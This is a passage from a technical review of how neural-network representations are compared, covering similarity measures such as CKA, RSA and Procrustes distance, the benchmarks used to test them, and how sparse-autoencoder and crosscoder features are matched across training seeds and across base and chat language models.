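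The small groups that Wang and colleagues found are therefore better read as a negative answer to a stricter question, whether each network contains almost everything that the other's neurons carry. A high CKA is compatible with that answer. This defence is weaker for CCA. A strict measure can give low scores everywhere and still rank the matching layer first, but CCA did not do so in the convolutional networks, so its scores there gave almost no information about which layers correspond. Kornblith and colleagues report no layer-matching accuracy for Wang and colleagues' method, so their results don't show whether it would have failed in the same way.

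### Changes that matter and changes that do not

The seed test treats any difference between seeds as noise. Ding and colleagues wanted a firmer basis, so they tested whether a measure's score responds to changes that affect what a representation can be used for, and not to other changes.

The first test used BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained from several random seeds. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one network was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 10 of the same network. Under Procrustes distance, layers of the same network had to be four or five apart before they differed more than the two seventh layers did.

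The order reversed when Ding and colleagues damaged a representation by removing principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first. They trained a linear classifier on what remained to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. They considered the damage detectable once the distance from the original exceeded the average distance between two models trained with different seeds. The classifier was 80 percent accurate before any components were removed, and guessing would give 50 percent.

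| Measure | Components removed before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA's blindness follows from its formula. If the components have variances λᵢ and only the largest k remain, linear CKA between the original and the damaged version is

√(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / √(sum of all λᵢ²)

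BERT's layers have 768 neurons, so removing the 97 percent of principal components with the lowest variance leaves 23. If the variance of the i-th component were proportional to 1/i, linear CKA between the original and reduced representations would still be 0.987.

Here CKA gives a high score to representations that differ in something useful, but the same arithmetic can also give a low score to representations that share something useful. Suppose two networks have identical versions of the 745 smaller components but unrelated versions of the largest 23. With the same variances, their CKA is about 0.025. The small components are still useful, since removing them reduced the advantage of BERT's classifier over guessing by more than half. Ding and colleagues always removed the smallest components first, so their test did not include this case.

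Larger benchmarks followed, with about 30,000 comparisons in total. Each used the representation that performed best on some task as the reference, and measured the rank correlation between the other representations' distance from it and their loss of accuracy. When the representations came from different layers, CKA had the highest correlations (0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks) and PWCCA the lowest (0.76 and 0.83). When they differed in the number of deleted components, PWCCA reached 0.87 and CKA only 0.75. Procrustes distance was close to the best in both cases.

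Another benchmark undermines the assumption behind the seed test. It used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. Distances computed from ordinary sentences correlated with these differences at 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed therefore partly reflected real differences in how the models behaved.

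No measure did well when the networks were trained from scratch with different seeds and tested on unusual inputs. The highest correlation was 0.24 for sentences with antonyms, 0.12 for sentences with numbers and 0.06 for corrupted images. Ding and colleagues offer these cases as a challenge for future measures.

A difference in accuracy is also an incomplete standard. Two networks can reach the same accuracy while encoding mostly different things, like the pair (r, 3p) and (r, 3q) in the previous section. A measure that correctly assigned them a large distance would score worse on these benchmarks.

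### Six tests, 24 measures

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended the approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. In two of their six tests, similarity should fall as two networks differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three other tests use groups of networks trained under different conditions, and two networks from the same group should score higher than two from different groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial cue indicated the label, or how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs to make the networks robust. In the sixth test, similarity should fall as two layers of the same network get farther apart.

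No measure did consistently well. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, a close relative of mKNN that divides the number of neighbours two representations share by the number that appear in either list. Differences in accuracy were hard to detect with any measure. In the examples that Klabunde and colleagues print in full, one per type of data, the highest correlation was 0.42.

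The test with artificial cues most directly addresses whether networks share features, because the researchers control which feature each network is likely to use. For a ResNet18 trained on photographs, CKA, RSA and Jaccard similarity all separated the groups perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, no measure exceeded 0.64, and CKA reached only 0.38. Chance level is the share of pairs within a group, which would be 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five groups of five.

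Even a perfect result is little help in interpreting low scores. It means that networks with different cues scored lower than networks with the same cue, which would be true if the scores were 0.90 for different cues and 0.95 for the same cue. Networks that use different cues may still share many other features of the photographs, and nobody knows how many, so there is no correct score to compare with. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns.

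A measure's performance can depend on details that papers often leave out, such as scaling. Two of the 24 measures are versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the analyst first scales each representation to the same overall size. In the test with random labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 for BERT and the unscaled version 0.86. But the scaled version was better at predicting differences in output between graph networks, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with −0.18 for the unscaled version.

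### Telling model families and brain regions apart

Researchers can also sort networks into families by architecture and training method, and test how well a measure separates them. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, did this with 35 image models in six families. Four families came from dividing convolutional networks and Transformers by whether they were trained with labels. The other two were ConvNeXt and Swin, which combine elements of both architectures. They measured the separation with d′, the mean score within families minus the mean score between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. They also computed the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random pair from the same family outscores a random pair from different families.

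| Measure | d′ | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.93 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes alignment | 3.03 | 0.90 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 0.81 |

Of the three methods that fit a map between models, those with more flexible maps were worse at separating the model families. RSA, which fits no map, separated them best. Wu and colleagues conclude that the stricter measures filter out incidental variation and preserve what is distinctive about each family.

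The same ranking could also mean that linear regression comes last because it is better at finding what the model families have in common. A convolutional network and a Transformer may encode many of the same features in different geometries. A measure that separates them sharply would then be responding to the geometry, and would give low scores to networks that share features. The experiment can't distinguish between the two interpretations, because the family labels indicate how the researchers built and trained each model, not which features it learned. Wu and colleagues describe the expectation that families should form separate clusters as a human intuition, and note that models from different families may converge.

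Brain recordings provide labels that do not depend on anyone's view of network architecture. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, a 2026 study by the same group, uses 40 sets of fMRI responses, from ten visual regions in each of four people who saw the same 1,000 photographs. A good measure should score the same region in two people as more similar than two different regions. Measures of geometry or of individual tuning separated the regions more reliably than linear regression did. They also separated the image models more reliably, with a d′ of 3.91 for linear CKA.

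The study also merges the measures into a single similarity network, strengthening links that several measures support and weakening links that appear in only one. The merged network separated both model families and brain regions more clearly than any single measure did. But merging would be a poor way to investigate a suspicious near-zero score, because it could weaken the one link that reveals shared features. For example, the pair with reversed variances, (10a, b) and (a, 10b), has a perfect linear regression score but CKA and RSA scores near zero.

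### Finding a known network among candidates

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well they predict brain recordings, and treat the highest-scoring network as the best model of the brain. But in primate recordings, very different architectures get almost the same score. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found that the standard deviation of scores across models was only 0.016 to 0.023 in three of the four visual areas they examined. Either the architectures are equally good models, or the method cannot distinguish them.

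One study tested similarity measures by using a known network in place of the brain. It recorded 3,000 neurons from a layer of this target network and compared them with six candidate networks, which included convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a Transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network that mixes information between patches of an image without convolution or attention). One candidate always had the same architecture as the target but was trained from a different seed, except for the MLP-Mixer, where the candidate was an exact copy. The inputs were 3,200 images of synthetic objects.

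With linear regression, the right architecture usually scored highest, except for several layers in three of the targets. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best match was the recurrent network CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who got this result for a brain area would have wrongly concluded that the area was recurrent. With CKA, the right architecture always scored highest, but some of the wrong ones scored nearly as high, even when the right candidate was an exact copy of the target.

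Han and colleagues summarize each result with an identifiability index:

(score of the right architecture − mean score of the others) / (sum of the two)

The index is zero if the right architecture has no advantage and one if all other architectures score zero. It reportedly depends heavily on the type of image, which is unrelated to the target's architecture.

This test checks for false similarity, where a wrong model scores too high. A measure does best on it by scoring every other architecture at zero, even if those architectures have learned the same features as the target. The test is therefore useful to someone trying to identify an architecture, but a measure chosen this way could easily understate what two different architectures share.

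### A scale with known points

All these tests compare networks with each other, and the correct relation between the networks is partly a guess. Khaous and Wisniewski instead compare networks with the distances between vowels, which can be measured without a network. Vowels differ mainly in the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which depend on how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard software estimates both formants from a recording. These two values give each vowel a position in a plane, from which the distances between vowels can be calculated.

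Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings in 15 languages, which distinguish between five and 28 vowels. For each network, they averaged the activations over all instances of a vowel to get one point per vowel. They then ran RSA with the formant plane in place of a second network. They did this for 27 representations, and the medians over the 15 languages give a scale:

| Representation | Median RSA with the vowel geometry |
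|---|---|
| The formant reference itself, sent through the same procedure | 0.99997 |
| Eight trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Three sets of spectral features, with no learning | 0.85 |
| Four neural audio codecs | 0.84 |
| Raw measurements of the four lowest formants | 0.76 |
| Nine untrained networks | 0.50 |
| An image model | 0.33 |

The first row is a positive control, which shows that the procedure can return a near-perfect score when the geometry matches the reference. The raw formants contain all the information in the reference, because they include the two measurements that define it, yet they score below features computed from the whole spectrum. The two extra formants and the analyst's choice of distance measure are enough to change the geometry.

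An untrained network scores 0.50 here, presumably because similar sounds produce similar activations even under random weights. Without such a scale, that score might look like moderate evidence that a network has learned about vowels. The untrained network scores 0.67 on linear CKA and 0.83 on a similarity score based on Procrustes alignment. The image model had never trained on sound, but it received the sound as pictures of its spectrum, so it too had access to acoustic structure.

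Khaous and Wisniewski express score differences as percentages of the distance between the untrained networks and a perfect score, which is about 0.50. On this scale, trained models outscore spectral features by a modest 9.4 percent with RSA, 8.7 percent with CKA and 6.7 percent with Procrustes alignment. The three measures also rank the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of that agreement comes from the wide gap between trained and untrained networks, and the correlations drop to between 0.78 and 0.91 without the controls.

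### The choice of vowels

Khaous and Wisniewski used the scale to measure how much a result depends on the inputs. They drew 500 random subsets at each of several sizes from the English recordings, which have 28 vowel categories. For each subset, they computed the gap between one trained speech model and one set of spectral features.

The average gap stayed between 0.054 and 0.059 as the number of categories rose from five to 28, but individual gaps depended heavily on which categories were used. Two analysts who each picked five at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap of 0.0545 they are both trying to measure. With five categories, the standard deviation of the gap was 0.144, so if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about one analyst in three would find the spectral features ahead. The standard deviation fell to 0.047 with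 12 categories and 0.023 with 20.

No simple description of a subset of vowels predicted its result well. Four statistics describing how the chosen vowels cover the plane explained only about a tenth of the variation in results. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore recommend that published comparisons list every category used.

Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories raised every score, by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations but only 0.03 for the six strongest. The advantage of a strong trained model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. A low score computed from fine categories may therefore look respectable after an analyst groups the inputs more coarsely, even though the networks have not changed.

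Other analysis choices also changed the results. Phoneticians often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to estimate. In Polish, raising the minimum vowel length from zero to 100 milliseconds changed the gap between the speech model and the spectral features from −0.047 to −0.002. Reporting each network's best layer also favours deep networks over single-layer features, and Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this accounts for 46 percent of the reported margin.

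Rankings were more stable than scores. With 14 vowel categories, the rankings of the 27 representations from two random choices of vowels correlated at 0.93. With five categories, the correlation fell to 0.54, and to 0.31 among only the trained models and spectral features. This is a practical problem for some languages in the sample. Spanish, for example, has five vowels, which give only ten distances to compare. If those distances were independent, the rank correlation between two unrelated geometries would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so a score equal to the image model's could easily arise by chance.

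The results on which vowels to compare come only from English, and only the effect of choosing the best layer was also tested outside speech. The reference is also a measurement, so if the software mismeasures a formant in the same way every time, the geometry will be wrong even though it is reproducible.

### When symmetric inputs force a zero

In the vowel study, the choice of inputs changed scores by a few tenths at most, but a symmetric set of inputs can change a score from nearly one to exactly zero. Suppose two networks encode a dot's direction of motion, θ. Network A has activations (cos θ, sin θ), and network B has (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). B's activations are a simple function of A's, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 and sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ.

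If the inputs are 12 directions spaced evenly around the circle, every covariance between the two networks is zero, and so are linear CKA, CCA and linear regression R². This follows from the symmetry of the inputs. Turning every direction by one step gives the same 12 inputs, so the covariances cannot change. But the turn rotates A's activations by one step and B's by two, and only a covariance table of all zeros stays the same under both rotations. Using more evenly spaced inputs would give the same result.

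If the inputs are instead many directions spread over a quarter of the circle, linear CKA between the same two networks is 0.98. Neither this score nor the one for the full circle summarises the relationship well. B responds identically to opposite directions and A does not, but the quarter circle contains no opposite directions, so the first score doesn't reflect this difference. On the full circle, the linear measures don't detect the relationship at all. mKNN would detect it, with a score of about 0.5 for many directions around the full circle, because half of an input's neighbours in B are also its neighbours in A.

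Experiments often use evenly spaced and fully balanced stimuli to keep one property from being confused with another. These stimuli also remove the correlations that a linear measure needs to detect a nonlinear relationship. An analyst who gets a score of almost exactly zero on a balanced set should recompute it on an irregular part of that set, then check whether any increase is larger than chance would produce and whether it also appears on new inputs.

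### What happens near zero

Most of these tests depend only on the order of the scores. These include layer matching, the rank correlations of Ding and colleagues, the ReSi tests, the area under the ROC curve and the search for the right architecture. Raising every score to the tenth power would turn 0.95 into 0.60 and 0.70 into 0.03, but it would not change the order or the results of these tests. Two measures can therefore do equally well even if one gives a pair of representations 0.70 and the other gives the same pair 0.03.

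The statistic d′ depends on the difference between mean scores relative to their spread, but not on where the scores lie on the scale. Means of 0.95 within families and 0.90 between them, with a spread of 0.0125, give a d′ of 4. So do means of 0.55 and 0.05 with a spread of 0.125. The score between families is close to zero only in the second case, and we cannot tell from d′ whether it should be.

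The vowel study comes closest to testing low scores because it links known cases to particular scores, but its lowest score is 0.33, for a model that still had access to the sound. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Khaous and Wisniewski used computer-generated images of simple shapes, where the factors that generated each image provide an exact reference. Averaged over nine conditions, raw pixels had an RSA of 0.69 with this reference, while a bank of Gabor filters, which respond to edges of particular orientations, scored −0.06. The experiment compares methods of choosing a layer and does not test whether the factors can be read from the filters' outputs, so the near-zero score could mean that the filters discard the factors or that they arrange them differently.

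The same study found that low-end scores can be sensitive to rounding errors. In untrained networks and in the image model, the average activations for different vowels point in almost the same direction, so the smallest distances between them are around one millionth. At single precision, rounding errors determined the order of these distances, which is all that rank correlation uses. Recomputing at double precision changed one score from 0.79 to 0.89, but no published score changed by more than 0.007.

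The direct evidence about near-zero scores comes from the designs described in earlier sections. Independent or shuffled data show what a measure returns when two representations share nothing. Simulations with known features show what it returns when they share a great deal. In the simulations of partial overlap by Liu and colleagues, the networks had at least 70 percent of their features in common. Neither design covers pairs that share a tenth of their features, which an analyst with a score of 0.03 would most like to know about.

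ReSi's artificial cues could fill this gap. A researcher could add ten independent cues to a set of images, train networks to report different selections of them, and compare pairs of networks that share none, one, five or all ten cues. Before comparing them, she would check that each network had learned its own cues and no others. The results would show how far above chance a single shared cue raises the score, and whether a cue with little variance raises it at all. The closest existing work on trained networks is by Lampinen and colleagues, who knew which easy and hard features each pair shared.

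## Comparing networks feature by feature

A similarity score for a whole layer doesn't reveal which features two networks share. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which earlier sections used to separate superposed features, allow a finer comparison. An analyst trains an SAE on each network, then looks in one SAE for a partner to each feature in the other. Like a whole-layer score, the share of features with a partner can be near zero even when the networks are the same.

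### Pairing features from two dictionaries

Each SAE feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines which activations trigger the feature, and the decoder direction is what the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. If two SAEs are trained on the same network, an analyst can compare these directions by cosine similarity. She also has to pair features across the two SAEs, because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

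Even unrelated dictionaries would produce pairs with some similarity. In a layer with 768 neurons, the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones has a cosine of about 0.15. Real decoder directions are not spread evenly, so the chance level is probably higher, but the usual threshold of 0.7 is still well above it.

Cosine similarity between features of separately trained networks is meaningless, because a neuron in one network does not correspond to the neuron at the same position in the other. The usual alternative is to run the same text through both networks, record how active each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is on every token, and pair the features whose activations correlate most. This requires both networks to divide text into the same tokens.

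Comparing features by correlation also works poorly for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on only one token in the sample. Any feature of the other network that is equally active on that token and three others will correlate with it at about 0.5, whatever the two features represent.

A feature of network A that has no close match in B's dictionary may be absent from B, or B's SAE may have split it into several narrower features. If A's dictionary has one feature for dogs and B's has three for different breeds, equally common, each breed feature correlates with the dog feature at only √(1/3), or 0.58. With ten breeds, the correlation falls to 0.32. B's SAE may also have merged A's feature with a related one, which lowers the correlation in the same way. To check for splitting, the analyst can try to predict A's feature from several of B's features together. The three breed features,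 for example, predict the dog feature perfectly. To check for merging, the analyst can try to predict B's feature from several of A's.

The remaining possibility is that B encodes the feature and this particular SAE missed it. Researchers can measure how often that happens by training two SAEs on one network.

### How much two SAEs of one network agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

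Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42 percent of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30 percent. The unshared features cannot reflect a difference between networks, because both SAEs in each pair were trained on the same network.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸). Some features therefore recur reliably across runs, while others rarely appear in more than one.

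The unshared features were often interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted which text would activate it. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored high. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10, no better than chance. If the two SAEs had come from different networks, a researcher might easily have concluded that only one network had a feature for these citations.

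Agreement also depends on how the SAE is built and trained. It fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which discourages large feature activations, agreed more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2, using smaller L1 SAEs, had found more than 90 percent of features in common. The 30 percent figure therefore does not apply to all SAEs.

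If Paulo and Belrose's procedure gave a 30 percent match between two different networks, that would be no evidence of a difference, since two SAEs trained on the same network match no better. A much lower match would be some evidence, provided that the SAEs had the same size, sparsity and amount of training, and that their features were paired by the same method. Paulo and Belrose compared directions, so anyone who pairs features by correlated activations needs a new same-network baseline. A high match between networks is still good evidence that they share features.

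### The effect of training data

An SAE can learn to reconstruct activations well long before its features become reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. To test reconstruction, they measured how well the language model predicted text when the SAE's output replaced the model's original activations. The SAE trained on 5 million activations did only slightly worse than the reference, and the other two came very close to it.

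The features were much less similar. In the table, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder directions matched the same feature in the reference SAE, and "shared" means that both cosines also exceeded 0.7. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of for each input separately.

| Training activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU with L1 penalty, same partner | ReLU with L1 penalty, shared |
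|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Only 2.2 percent of features matched, although the two SAEs come from the same network and reconstruct its activations almost equally well. The smaller SAE's features were still related to their partners, with an average cosine of 0.454 between decoder directions, while the best of 16,384 random directions in a layer of this width would reach only about 0.08. A low count of shared features can therefore mean that many pairs fell moderately short of the threshold, so an analyst should look at the whole distribution of similarities.

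Even these figures may be too favourable. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the matched features have the same position in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. They probably started from the same ones, which would make them more alike than two SAEs with different seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data should converge to the same features as one trained on all of it. The two SAEs must have the same objective, there must be enough data to represent that objective accurately, training must come close to the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. Paulo and Belrose trained both of their SAEs on the same data, so a difference in data cannot explain their result. Either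 training stops at different local optima, as they suggest, or several dictionaries are equally good, in which case more data alone would not make the SAEs agree.

### Comparing SAE features across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the features of different models are arranged similarly, even if the features themselves differ. Each row of a representation here is a feature, represented by its decoder direction, rather than an input as in earlier sections. A high score means that features close together in one model's dictionary tend to have partners close together in the other's.

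This requires a pairing, so Lan and colleagues matched each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most, using about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of web text. They then filtered the pairs:

- They dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding.
- They required the two features to have at least one keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each most strongly.
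- They removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1.
- Where several features had the same partner, they removed the duplicates to leave a one-to-one pairing.

Typically about 20 percent of the pairs remained. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, those pairs had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the same features at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for the random pairs. RSA also requires the distances between features to agree, so its lower score suggests that a linear map relates the two arrangements much better than a rotation does.

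The scores were also high for many groups of related features. Between two Pythia models, 24 pairs of features for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against a random baseline of 0.15. But between two Gemma models, 21 pairs of features for countries scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The random baseline shows that the score depends on which features are paired, but it uses only features that passed the filter. The filter keeps features that already behave alike in both models, so the score of 0.70 describes only the most comparable fifth of the features. A better control is to put an unrelated network through the whole procedure, including the filter. Lan and colleagues did this with a Pythia model whose weights they had randomized, except those that convert tokens into vectors. Only about 1 percent of pairs passed the filter,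 and those had very low scores.

The scores can also be low for reasons that have nothing to do with the networks. In one comparison of Pythia layers, SVCCA was 0.03 when several features could be matched to the same partner, and 0.35 after Lan and colleagues removed those duplicates. When they trained two SAEs on Pythia 70M with different seeds, the average score for the same layer was 0.376, well below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. Lan and colleagues think the Pythia features were less reliable because these SAEs had relatively little training. By contrast, two SAEs trained on a tiny one-layer model scored 0.94 after filtering.

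The same-network baseline therefore varies too much to carry over from one experiment to another. Lan and colleagues also report a score of 0.3 between late layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, with only 7 percent of pairs left after filtering. Without a score for two SAEs from one of those models, we can't tell whether 0.3 is low.

### Why the spaces can match when the features do not

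Two dictionaries can cover the same part of a layer's activation space and still have no matching features. Suppose that four features in one SAE point along four perpendicular axes. Four features in the other SAE span the same four-dimensional space but point along

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

Suppose one set of features lies along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and a second set lies along four other perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, no features match, although a rotation turns one set into the other exactly. If the activations in this space are sparser along one set of directions, training should favour that set. Otherwise, the choice may depend on the random seed.

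In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in real SAEs. Features that did not recur across seeds were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that seed dependence often comes from an ambiguous choice of directions within a shared subspace, not from noise alone.

They also found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. Unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. An unmatched feature with a large effect on the model's predictions is therefore more surprising than one with a small effect, and better evidence of a difference between networks.

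A high score for the whole space can also overstate how much the individual features have in common. For example, 40 percent of each feature's squared length might lie in ten directions that encode its general topic, such as law or medicine, with the other 60 percent spread evenly over 600 directions that encode its specific meaning. If paired features agree exactly on topic but are otherwise unrelated, their average cosine is 0.4, and hardly any pair passes the threshold. Yet linear CKA between the two sets of decoder directions is about 0.96, because the ten topic directions dominate the score. Both dictionaries group legal features together, but they may contain different legal features.

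### Features that seem exclusive to one model

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns a single dictionary for both networks, so their features don't need to be paired afterwards. For each input, it uses both networks' activations to compute one activation f for every feature. It then reconstructs each network's activations using a separate decoder direction for each feature, d_A for one network and d_B for the other. If a feature helps to reconstruct only one network's activations, its decoder direction for the other network should shrink to zero.

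Researchers have used crosscoders mainly to study fine-tuning, by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it. They classify each feature by the relative length of its two directions:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A value of 1 means the feature has no direction in the base model, 0 means it has none in the chat model, and 0.5 means its directions in the two models are equally long. Early results showed a distinct group of features near 1, which looked like concepts the model had learned during fine-tuning.

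*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of these features were also present in the base model. The original crosscoders used an L1 penalty proportional to f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), which can hide a shared feature in two ways.

One is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and f = 1 whenever it is present. In a simplified crosscoder, the loss for a direction of length d is ½(strength − d)² + μd, where μ sets the size of the penalty. The best length is the strength minus μ, or zero if that is negative. With μ = 0.3, the direction has length 0.7 in the chat model and zero in the base model. Δ is then exactly 1, even though the base model has the feature at a quarter of the chat model's strength.

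The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder represents one shared feature as two exclusive ones. If the feature has the same strength in both models, a single shared entry with two directions of length 1 has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1. Two separate entries, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction, have the same total penalty, (1 + 0) + (0 + 1), so training does not favor the shared entry.

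To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. They take a feature that seems exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the activations of each model:

β = the value that minimizes Σᵢ ‖β · f(xᵢ) · d_chat − h(xᵢ)‖²

Here h(xᵢ) is the model's activation vector for input xᵢ. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.25, which matches the feature's true relative strength.

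They also compute this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it failed to reconstruct. A high ratio in the unreconstructed part points to shrinkage, because the base model's reconstruction left out the feature. A high ratio in the reconstruction points to decoupling, because other entries already supply the feature.

Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder with one that used BatchTopK. BatchTopK limits the number of active features instead of penalizing the length of their directions, so it does not directly push a weak direction toward zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two entries count as two active features toward the limit. The table shows how many features had a Δ of at least 0.9, and how many of those were false, meaning their ratio was above 0.6.

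| Fine-tuned model | L1: seemingly exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: seemingly exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

Many of the remaining L1 features were also doubtful. For the Gemma chat model, only 201 of the 3,176 L1 features had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 979 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ.

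Some exclusive features survived the check, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences. But Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder does not show whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed when an existing one is active. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, so the models seem to encode the same concept but use it on different inputs.

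BatchTopK may also err in the opposite direction, by missing features that only one model has. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. The zeros for the medical and reasoning models could therefore mean either that fine-tuning added no features or that shared features displaced the ones it added.

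Minder and colleagues tested whether the chat-specific features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and comparing the predictions with the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ closed 50 percent of the gap early in a response, while the other half closed 6 percent. With L1, ranking by Δ did not identify the important features, but ranking by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

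The crosscoder's dictionary did not capture the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all the crosscoder's features together. Because the experiment ran only in the chat model, it shows that the chat model uses these features but not whether the base model would respond to them.

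### Testing a claim that only one network has a feature

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in network A that has no match in network B. She should first train several SAEs on each network, changing only the seed, and match features within and between networks by the same method. If A's other SAEs don't recover the feature either, its absence from B's dictionary is weak evidence that the networks differ.

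If a fraction p of the SAEs trained on network A recover a feature, and SAEs trained on network B would recover it equally often if B had it, then m SAEs trained on B would all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. For a feature recovered in half of runs, one SAE would miss it 50 percent of the time, and five would all miss it about 3 percent of the time. For a feature recovered in 90 percent of runs, two SAEs would both miss it only 1 percent of the time.

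She also needs to know what similarity an unrelated partner would reach. She can get this baseline by shuffling the text between the networks, but she has to repeat the whole search on the shuffled data, including any filters, just as she would when choosing the best of many layers. The sample should contain many examples of the feature, and she should check whether several of B's features together predict it.

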